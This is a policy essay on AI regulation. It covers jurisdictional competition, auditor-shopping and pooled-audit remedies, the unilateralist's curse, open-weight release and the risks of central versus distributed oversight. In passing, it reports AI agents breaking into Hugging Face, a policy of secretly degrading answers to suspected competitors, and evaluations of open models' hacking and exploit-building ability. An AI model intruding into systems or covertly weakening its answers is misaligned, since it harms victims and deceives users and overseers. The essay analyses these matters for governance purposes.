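Governments want AI companies. California is home to 32 of the world's top 50, and critics of its 2025 frontier AI law warned that it could push development out of the state, as StateScoop reports. States also compete hard for data centres, mainly by offering tax breaks. In 2025 Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, found that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to data centres. A state that can offer tax breaks has less need to offer weak safety rules, and many voters now dislike data centres.

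Most current AI rules probably cost large developers too little to make them relocate. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture for outside evaluation costs about $100 million every six months, or roughly 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Small companies have stronger grounds for complaint. Collin McCune of the investor Andreessen Horowitz warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups lack the resources to navigate, according to Fortune (2025). But the frontier laws exempt small companies from their most expensive requirements.

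A rule that delayed a new model by six months, or banned a kind of training, would cost a developer far more than an audit would. Such rules might matter most for safety, but they would also give the developer good reason to move its training elsewhere.

### Rules attached to market access

A government can prevent this by applying its rule to everyone who sells in its market. The EU's AI Act covers companies that put AI systems on the European market wherever they are based, so an American developer can't avoid it by staying in America. A developer that earns $1 billion a year in profit from Europe would obey a rule that costs it $30 million rather than stop selling there.

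A developer that makes a safer model to comply with a European rule may follow the same rule elsewhere. If selling the safer model in the rest of the world costs another $20 million a year, but maintaining a separate, less safe one costs $50 million, the developer will sell the safer model everywhere. If Europe only requires a label on the screen, the developer can cheaply show the label only to Europeans. Rules about how developers train a model are therefore more likely to spread than rules about how it appears to users.

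The political scientist David Vogel called the spread of strict rules the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California has long set stricter limits on car exhaust than the federal government, and federal law lets other states adopt California's limits. Because Californians buy so many cars, manufacturers designed cars to meet the state's rules. German carmakers that had done this for their exports then had reason to support stricter limits in Europe, where some rivals were less prepared.

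Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, described a similar "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. She argues that the EU can set rules for the world when it has a large market, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, when the rules protect customers who won't move, and when companies find it impractical to make different products for different places. But developers sometimes treat Europe differently. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because of unpredictable regulation, although its main dispute was over personal data rather than the AI Act.

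Market access has other limits as a source of leverage. A small country can't do much if a developer would rather lose its customers there than obey. It also has little power over a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights and earns nothing in the country. A rule about sales doesn't cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research, though a government could bar the developer from selling anything until it shows that its research is safe.

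### When competition serves citizens

Competition can also improve governments. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout imagined people choosing a town as they would choose a product. People willing to pay high taxes for good schools would live in different towns from people who would rather have neither. A town that wasted money would lose residents. Similarly, a state that makes companies fill in a pointless form may drop it when companies start to leave, without making anyone worse off.

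Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. He also assumed that one town's decisions don't affect another's residents. That last assumption is reasonable for rules on how schools use AI to mark essays, but false for rules on a model that can attack hospitals in other countries, because the victims can't protect themselves by moving to a more careful state.

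### Delaware and company charters

American companies can register in any state, and that state's law governs relations between their managers and shareholders wherever they do business. A company can therefore escape that state's rules on these relations by registering in another state. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are registered in Delaware, a state of about a million people that gets at least a fifth of its general revenue from company taxes and fees.

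William Cary, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) that Delaware was leading a race to the bottom by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies governed by bad law, so managers had reason to choose good law.

Share prices don't clearly support either side. In *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004), Guhan Subramanian found that small Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere from 1991 to 1996, but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98% of his sample by size, showed no difference in any year from 1991 to 2002.

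More recently, Delaware changed its law under competitive pressure. In 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and the company moved its registration to Texas. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to sue over deals with controlling owners, partly to stop other companies from following Tesla. The change may or may not have been good for shareholders.

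Winter's reply works less well for AI safety. Investors can protect themselves from a bad company law by paying less for the shares, but people harmed by a model usually have no dealings with its developer, so they can't charge the developer for the risk.

### Ships and port inspections

Shipowners can register a ship in a country it never visits and operate it under that country's rules. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands accept foreign owners and together register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity. Critics call such registrations "flags of convenience".

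In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off France and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain the dangerous ones. They now publish a ranking of the countries where ships are registered and inspect ships from low-ranked countries more often, so registering in a country with lax standards can cause an owner delays and expense.

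The share of European port inspections that ended in a ship's detention fell from about 9% in 2001 to under 5% in 2005. Inspections probably helped, though owners were also scrapping old ships. Liberia and the Marshall Islands are now among the flags that European inspectors rate highly. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), Elizabeth DeSombre concludes that competition between flags has produced something closer to a race to the middle, because registries raised their standards when ports and customers punished those with low ones.

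The port inspections worked by making access to a market depend on safety, as the EU does with AI. But a developer can serve European customers from computers in Texas, where EU inspectors can't walk in as they could onto a ship in port. An AI regulator would have to require access to the model and its safety records as a condition of sale.

### Environmental standards

Economists have long looked for this kind of race in environmental rules. In a 1995 review of American manufacturing, Adam Jaffe and colleagues found little evidence that these rules had much effect on competitiveness. Compliance made up only about 2% of total costs in most industries, which was rarely enough to determine where companies built factories.

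The effects were larger in heavily polluting industries. In a 2002 paper, Michael Greenstone compared American counties under strict and less strict air-quality rules. Between 1972 and 1987, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of this work may have moved to less strict counties, so the national loss was probably smaller.

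Companies do respond to expensive rules, but governments don't necessarily weaken theirs as a result. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), David Konisky studied how American states enforced federal pollution laws. States responded to what competing states did, but he found little sign that they followed laxer competitors and ignored stricter ones, as they would in a race to the bottom. Federal minimum standards may have helped prevent such a race.

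Safety rules are currently a small part of AI developers' costs, as environmental rules are for the average manufacturer but not for heavy polluters. That could change if governments began to restrict training itself.

### Colorado's rewrite

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take care that AI didn't discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. The state postponed the law in 2025, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

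There is some evidence of competition. When Polis signed the original law, he said he worried about its effect on the state's technology industry and asked legislators to improve it. But almost no other state had such a law in 2024 or in 2026, so Colorado's competitors had not become laxer in the meantime.

New federal pressure came in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it before any court had ruled. The timing suggests that federal pressure mattered more than fear of losing companies to Texas or Utah. If so, the central government helped to lower Colorado's standard without setting one of its own, and the case is not an example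 of distributed control failing.

### The EU's delay

Europe's technical standards were late, which was a good reason to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties whatever other countries did. But many European politicians also wanted to help their companies compete. In 2024 the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had warned in a report for the European Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies.

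Missing standards explain the EU's delay of the high-risk duties better than competition does, though competition may have made the delay more popular. If the EU had mainly been trying to attract frontier developers, it would probably have relaxed the rules that apply to them. It kept the safety duties for the most capable models, which had started in August 2025. The law that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the EU postpones the high-risk duties again, competition will look like the better explanation.

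### Illinois and California

Illinois tightened its rules instead, requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers while the federal government was attacking state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Neither company could escape the audits by moving out of California, and both can afford them more easily than smaller rivals.

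California has repeatedly considered requiring AI audits and then dropped the requirement. An early version of its 2025 frontier AI law required yearly audits, as did early versions of bills on health care and companion chatbots. By July 2026, the state had not enacted an AI audit requirement in any of these areas.

Competition could explain the difference, because California has far more AI companies to lose than Illinois, where no leading developer is based. But companies with many local employees can also influence legislators without threatening to leave. Business groups gave another reason in a letter opposing a California bill on auditors, calling the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". Illinois has given the industry until 2028 to develop. Two states are too few to tell these explanations apart, but Illinois shows that a state can raise its standards without waiting for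 others.

### A market for private regulators

A developer can change its auditor much more easily than it can move to another country. This matters because several governments now want private organisations to do much of the checking of AI.

In *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose the most complete version:

1. A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars.
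2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve those outcomes.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and can switch to another.
4. The government checks the results and takes away the licences of regulators that fail.

For frontier models, the government might require "high confidence" that a model won't help terrorists make biological weapons. A group of experts would license companies to test models for this, and each developer would have to hire one of these companies. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will attract investors and engineers who will invent better tests than a government could. They also think governments will find it easier to supervise five or ten of these private regulators than a thousand AI companies.

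They argue that the private regulators would compete on price and efficiency rather than leniency, because all of them must achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep their licences. This is plausible for car accidents, which happen often enough to measure, but much less so for rare disasters. If a lax regulator lets the yearly chance of a catastrophe rise from 0.1% to 1%, there is still a 95% chance that nothing happens in five years, so its results would probably look the same as a careful regulator's. The government would have to judge the quality of each regulator's tests, which requires the expertise that the proposal was supposed to make less necessary.

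Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, there may not be enough work for several regulators. They also acknowledge that regulators might collude with one another, and that a government might not spend enough on supervising them. They cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which followed years of underfunded federal oversight.

### California's two laws on AI auditors

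On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws that create part of such a market. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check whether an AI company's internal controls meet state law.

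SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier, though earlier drafts gave developers a strong reason to. One made a verifier's certificate a defence against lawsuits over harm, and a later one had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The final law provides only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. Developers therefore have less to gain from a lenient certificate, but also less reason to seek any certificate.

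The state also gave up much of its own role. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed amendments in August that removed a proposed safety commission and state-written standards for AI. It still opposed the bill, partly because it required few specific qualifications for verifiers. The criticism is fair, although the group had just praised removing standards that could have made the audits more consistent. OpenAI called the finished laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, according to CIO Dive.

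Both laws let a developer pay its own auditor. A verifier under SB 813 can't accept payment that depends on its findings. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor can't check its own work or assign an employee who held a relevant job at the developer in the past year. An early draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a developer for a year after auditing it. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job with the developer right after finishing a favourable report on it.

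Neither law requires the developer to publish its audit. The auditor gives the report to the developer and must keep its records for ten years.

### How a developer can shop for leniency

A developer that chooses its auditor can pick one with a reputation for easy tests, or threaten to leave one that is too strict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that even without an explicit threat, an auditor may feel that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. An auditor with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left, and few other frontier developers could replace that client.

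Shopping for auditors can mislead the public even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each auditor has a 20% chance of missing it and passing the model. If the developer hires three auditors and publishes only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With five auditors it is 67%. Extra audits would help the developer less if the auditors all missed the same flaws. A state could prevent this selective publication by making developers register every audit before it starts and disclose how it ended.

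### Credit ratings before 2008

Banks shopped in this way before the financial crisis of 2008. They combined thousands of home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to judge how safe these were. If one agency refused to give a security the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). The official inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's rated about 30 mortgage securities AAA every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

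In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, a third large credit rating agency. As Fitch gained business, the two established agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults. This is a serious problem for any proposal that relies on auditors competing for clients.

AI audits have some of the features that made mortgage ratings unreliable. The products are new and complicated, there is little history of failures to learn from, and one client can be worth a lot of money. Ratings of ordinary company bonds, which agencies had studied for decades, were much more reliable. But many investors could only buy securities with a high rating, which created a demand for high ratings that AI audits mostly lack so far. As laws and customers begin to depend on AI audits, developers will have more reason to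 look for lenient auditors.

### Three remedies

A state can license auditors and punish the lenient ones. California's agency will be able to suspend verifiers for conflicts of interest or poor work, and Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make large developers hire a federally licensed verifier. Licensing removes obvious frauds, but developers can still choose the most lenient licensed auditor. Licensing also takes money and expertise. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the state's auditor scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year, a small fraction of what one developer is reportedly paying one evaluator.

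LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudged a model would lose its own money, so it would have a strong reason to check safeguards properly and charge careless developers more.

This works best for harms that an insurer can afford. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $10 billion. A safeguard that halves the chance would save the public $2.5 billion a year in expected damage, but save the insurer only $50 million, so the insurer wouldn't insist on it if it cost $100 million. Insurers also have few past AI disasters from which to estimate the risk. And they compete for customers, so some might accept weak safeguards.

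The other remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes AI companies pay into a common fund. An independent administrator would choose and pay a qualified auditor for each job. A company could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, but couldn't pick a replacement or withhold payment because it disliked the findings. Anthropic has also suggested pooled or government funding for evaluators.

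The evidence for this proposal is unusually good. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 of these factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. Rechecking a chimney's emissions is also much easier than rechecking whether a model might deceive its developer.

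Assigning auditors makes the administrator a single target for capture, and an auditor with guaranteed work may have less reason to improve its methods. Kalkar and colleagues admit that most of the bodies their plan needs don't exist yet or have no legal power to do the job. The plan would also need a legislature to overrule companies that prefer to choose their own auditors. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have an independent board assign rating agencies to the securities for which banks most often shopped around. The final law only asked regulators to study the idea, and they never adopted it.

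## Mistakes made by one decision-maker and by many

Lenient auditors and hurried developers gain something when they lower a standard, but even developers and regulators who want only what is best for the public can misjudge how dangerous a model is. The number of people who decide affects which mistakes they make and how far the damage spreads.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 many Australian landowners could have imported wild rabbits, which the country almost entirely lacked. Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two from England, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. It took only one optimistic landowner to introduce them, however many of his neighbours would have advised against it.

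Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of many actors decides for all of them. Suppose a step would be harmful, and each of n actors independently has a chance p of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that all of them get it right is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

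1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one releases it rises from 40% with 10 developers to 92% with 50, even though each developer is just as careful.

The unilateralist's curse resembles a problem in auctions. If bidders' estimates of an item's value are right on average, the winner is usually someone who overestimated it. Similarly, a developer that releases a model when all the others have declined has probably underestimated the danger.

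Requiring everyone's agreement causes the opposite problem. Suppose five developers each estimate the value of a release, and their errors follow a normal distribution. If the true harm or benefit is as large as one standard deviation of those errors, each developer judges wrongly 16% of the time. The model that Bostrom and colleagues use then gives these chances of release:

| Who decides | A harmful model comes out | A useful model comes out |
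|---|---|---|
| One developer, on behalf of all five | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of the five | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 42% |

Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example of the problem with vetoes, since any of its five permanent members can block a resolution that the others consider good for the world.

Developers could partly correct for the curse without talking to one another. Each would ask what it should conclude if it were the only one in favour of a release, and would require a stronger case before going ahead. In one version of the model, a lone actor should proceed if its estimate of the value is above zero, but when there are four actors, each should proceed only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

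Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest simpler rules, such as a majority vote. But it is hard to say who should vote. A vote among developers able to release a dangerous model would leave out the public and any developer that had thought the model too dangerous to build. Developers that voted to withhold a product might also break antitrust law. A national law would bind every developer in one country, but the most optimistic country would then decide for the whole world whether a model was released.

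### Whether unilateral action usually does good

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, replies that history is full of people who were right to act alone, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors in Vienna wash their hands in the 1840s. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform and that a general rule against acting alone would slow progress further.

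Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule might not have improved history. They suggest that people remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have helped by offsetting people's excessive respect for authority.

The essay makes a good case against discouraging dissent in general, but it is less convincing about irreversible steps. Semmelweis could have stopped the hand-washing if more patients had died, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back. The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, though it argues that well-meaning people add little to the danger there. A model that can hack into power stations is more like weapons technology than hand-washing.

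### Open-weight release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that each developer decides for itself whether to publish a model's weights, without a shared standard. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to test it further. It deliberately trained the model to carry out malicious tasks, concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published the weights. Within weeks the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Their decisions may have been right, but if they were wrong, OpenAI's caution would not prevent the resulting harm.

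A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its ability to correct a mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban criminals, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards, and according to Özcan and colleagues, the Hugging Face website offered thousands of models altered in this way in 2025.

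The number of developers who could make this mistake grows with time. When a dangerous capability first appears, perhaps two developers have it. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing its model, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. Once ten developers have the capability, that chance is about 40%. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough guide to how long the world has to prepare, unless someone steals the weights first.

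Most estimates of the lag in 2026 fall between four and eight months. In May, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months for general capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading American models, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. For hacking, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in the summer, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October.

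AISI tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On one of the longer attacks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind closed models.

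The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these scores overstate how easily a model could attack a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

Several months' warning helps only if defenders use it. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, could exploit this delay. The model worked backwards from such fixes to build attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

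### The benefits of openness and the test of added risk

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a developer. It also keeps the model if the developer stops offering it or a government orders a suspension. When Anthropic switched off two of its models for 18 days in June 2026, nobody could have switched off an open-weight model running on a hospital's own computers. Independent researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety research.

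Open-weight models can also help the victims of an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on closed models blocked parts of Hugging Face's investigation because they misclassified it as hacking, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

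A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that Amodei thinks the imbalance is worst in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence took years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed, rather than a ban on open weights. Critics suspect Anthropic of protecting its business from cheaper competitors.

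One way to weigh these benefits and dangers is to ask how much risk a release would add to what people can already do. OpenAI used this test for gpt-oss, and Kapoor and colleagues proposed a version of it in 2024. If a model explains how to make a poison, but chemistry textbooks already do too, publishing its weights adds little danger. A regulator who applies the test avoids blaming open models for crimes that people could commit without them.

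But small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year with existing tools, and each new open model raises the number by 5%. Every developer can truthfully say that it has added little, yet after ten models there are 163 attacks a year. A mistaken release also makes the next one easier to justify, because the dangerous capability is already available. To avoid this, a developer could also compare its model with what was available on a fixed date, such as two years earlier.

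### Decentralised training

The curse would be worse if many more groups could train powerful models. The need for large data centres now keeps the number of such groups small. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines techniques that might change this. Chips that train a model together usually have to exchange updates constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods reduce this communication, often by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough.

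A large company can use these methods to train one model in several data centres, but it still controls the whole process. In decentralised training, volunteers or small companies contribute chips from around the world, and in its purest form no central body coordinates them. If some leave, the others can carry on.

Distributed control would make mistakes both more likely and harder to reverse. Running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialised chips, most of them in data centres that a government can find. But a network of home computers that trained and ran its own model would have no owner to sue and no central way to shut it down. A developer could also split its training between several cloud providers to stay below the computing threshold at which a law applies.

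Decentralised training is still mostly a prospect. By 2025, several startups had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, but these performed worse than others of similar size, and no system was fully decentralised. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt the same techniques and have far more chips. They also see benefits, such as letting hospitals train a model together without handing over their records, and reducing the power of a few developers.

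### When a single decision-maker is wrong

A central body avoids the unilateralist's curse, but its mistakes apply everywhere. Suppose it wrongly forbids a useful product 20% of the time. If ten national bodies err independently at the same rate, the chance that all ten forbid a given useful product is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

This comparison makes distribution look better than it is, because on average two of the ten bodies will still wrongly refuse the product, leaving their countries without it. The main advantage of distribution is that countries can learn from each other's results. Suppose the product is an AI system for reading scans that would save 1,000 lives a year in each country. In the first year, either arrangement loses 2,000 lives on average. If the countries that refused the system see the results elsewhere and approve it after a year, they avoid further losses.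 If a central body refuses it, no country has results to learn from. Over five years, the expected loss from a central body that never reconsiders is 10,000 lives.

The same reasoning applies to a harmful product if each country can keep it out. If two of ten countries approve a scan reader that misses tumours, the other eight can learn from their mistake. But countries can't keep out a model whose weights have been published, so one wrong approval affects all of them. If ten bodies each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous models, the chance that at least one approves a given dangerous model is 89%.

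A sole decision-maker may also take longer to discover its mistakes. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski describes safety as "error correction" and wants a publicly supported research centre where many scientists can study advanced AI. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers if a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Fewer outsiders could recognise such a mistake if all the experts worked for one developer.

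### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

A central body may make mistakes even if its staff are brilliant, because they lack knowledge that other people have. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He noted that much useful knowledge concerns particular places and moments, such as which machine is idle or which ship is half-empty. No planner could collect it all before it went out of date, but prices let people act on it anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere use less of it, though few of them know the cause of the shortage.

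Some problems with AI are also local. A nurse may notice that a system misreads the abbreviations her hospital uses, and a teacher may see that another confuses children who are learning English. A national agency would hear about these problems late, if at all, and its single rule for every hospital or school would probably suit some of them badly.

Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge is much weaker when the decision is whether to release a dangerous model. People such as nurses and teachers don't know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A few specialists can test this, and they may have to keep the results secret. Prices don't reflect the danger either, because a model's price leaves out the harm it does to people who neither buy nor sell it. Hayek accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices fail to account for harms such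 as factory smoke.

### Slow and inflexible institutions

A correct decision can come too late to help. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to cut them by 38%. The later talks also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties doesn't account for the whole delay. But frontier AI changes so fast that a delay that long could make an agreement useless. If the leading developer kept changing as often as it did from 2024 to mid-2026, it would change more than fifty times in 91 months.

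Central bodies can act quickly. The US government, for example, needed no treaty to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Delay is most likely when a central body has many members and each can hold up the rest. Such a body has the veto problem as well as the weaknesses of central control.

Institutions can also fail to adapt after they start work. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for workers' rights, struggled to reform its membership and rule-making in the 1990s. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective central institution can stand in the way of a better one. Its public failure might also discourage governments from trying again. A system of many institutions fails completely only if they all fail at once.

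One view is that an institution's design matters more than whether it is centralised. For example, legislators have to reconsider a law that expires after three years. The treaty that creates an AI agency could also let the agency update its tests without a new round of treaty negotiations.

### The American coronavirus test

The United States relied on one test at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. On 4 February 2020 the Food and Drug Administration authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. When state and local laboratories tried the kits, many found signs of the virus in control samples that contained none. CDC scientists later traced the faults to contamination and a design flaw.

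Any laboratory could have made such a mistake. This one did so much damage because the emergency rules prevented other laboratories from using their own tests on patients without the FDA's authorisation. On 26 February the FDA let laboratories leave out the faulty component, and on 29 February it made using their own tests much easier. By then the virus had been spreading unnoticed for weeks. Researchers in Seattle discovered this partly by testing swabs from a flu study without the required approval. They found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled recently.

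South Korea found its first case at about the same time as the United States. It authorised a private company's test on 4 February and several others soon afterwards. By the end of the month it had tested tens of thousands of people, while American public laboratories had tested a few thousand samples at most. South Korea also had a central authority approving tests, but that authority did not depend on a single test.

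The FDA had good reason to worry about unreliable tests. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorisation. Many were inaccurate, and the FDA tightened the rules in May. But while a country can replace a bad test, it can't recover weeks in which it was unable to find infected people.

An AI agency could repeat the CDC's mistake by requiring every developer to use one official test for dangerous capabilities. If the test missed a way of making a virus more infectious, every model with that ability could pass. The agency could still require the official test but also accept warnings from others, so that a flaw in the test wouldn't hide the danger.

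### When many decision-makers make the same mistake

Agencies' errors, like their exposure to capture, are rarely independent. Ten agencies might even ask the same AI model to check a developer's safety documents. Suppose ten agencies are each wrong 20% of the time, but sometimes all follow the same adviser, who is also wrong 20% of the time:

| How often all ten follow the same adviser | At least one is wrong | All ten are wrong |
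|---|---|---|
| Never | 89% | 0.00001% |
| Half the time | 55% | 10% |
| Always | 20% | 20% |

Ten agencies that always follow the same adviser in effect make one decision. Shared advice reduces the risk that any one of them approves something disastrous, but it greatly increases the risk that all of them refuse something useful. Majority votes also lose much of their value because, as Bostrom and colleagues note, voting reduces a group's bias only if its members' biases are at least partly independent.

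AI models could be a source of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. An agency that uses a second model to check the first may therefore learn less than it expects.

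Different laws can share the same error too. California, New York and Illinois all set the same computing threshold, so none of their laws will cover a dangerous model trained just below it, and the three together protect against this mistake no better than one would. The EU's lower threshold would probably cover the model.

Agencies may also share errors if they test models together. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, before its planned open-weight release. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. A joint evaluation saves scarce experts' time, but two separate ones would be more likely to reveal a fault in either. The institutes could share their results while keeping some of their tests different. A comment on the essay about the unilateralist's curse similarly recommends that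 individuals form their own opinions but take other people's into account before doing anything important.

### Reversible and irreversible steps

Which arrangement makes the less costly mistakes depends largely on whether anyone can undo them. Suppose five developers each misjudge 16% of models, independently, and half of all models are harmful. Withholding a useful model costs the public $10 billion. Releasing a harmful one costs $100 billion if nobody can recall it, but only $2 billion if its developer can switch it off within days. The average cost of mistakes per model, in billions of dollars, is:

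| Who decides | If nobody can recall a release | If the developer can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, on behalf of all five | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Any one of the five | 28.9 | 0.6 |
| A majority of the five | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| All five together | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Letting each developer decide alone is better than leaving the decision to one of them when a release is reversible, but much worse when it isn't. A majority vote does best in both cases, although the table leaves out the time a vote takes. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would make the same errors, and each of the four rules would work only as well as having one developer decide. A second, different test would then help more than any change in the voting rules.

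A developer can often postpone an irreversible decision by making a reversible one first. It can sell access to a model running on its own servers, watch how people misuse it for several months, and then decide whether to publish the weights. If it finds a serious danger during that time, it can still switch the model off.

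## One frontier AI project or several

Merging the leading AI developers into a single project would be hard to reverse. A government that later wanted to restore competition would have to break up the most capable organisation in the field, and that organisation might resist. This is a reason to compare one project with several before merging them.

### What a single project could be

Proposals differ mainly in which governments would be in charge. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

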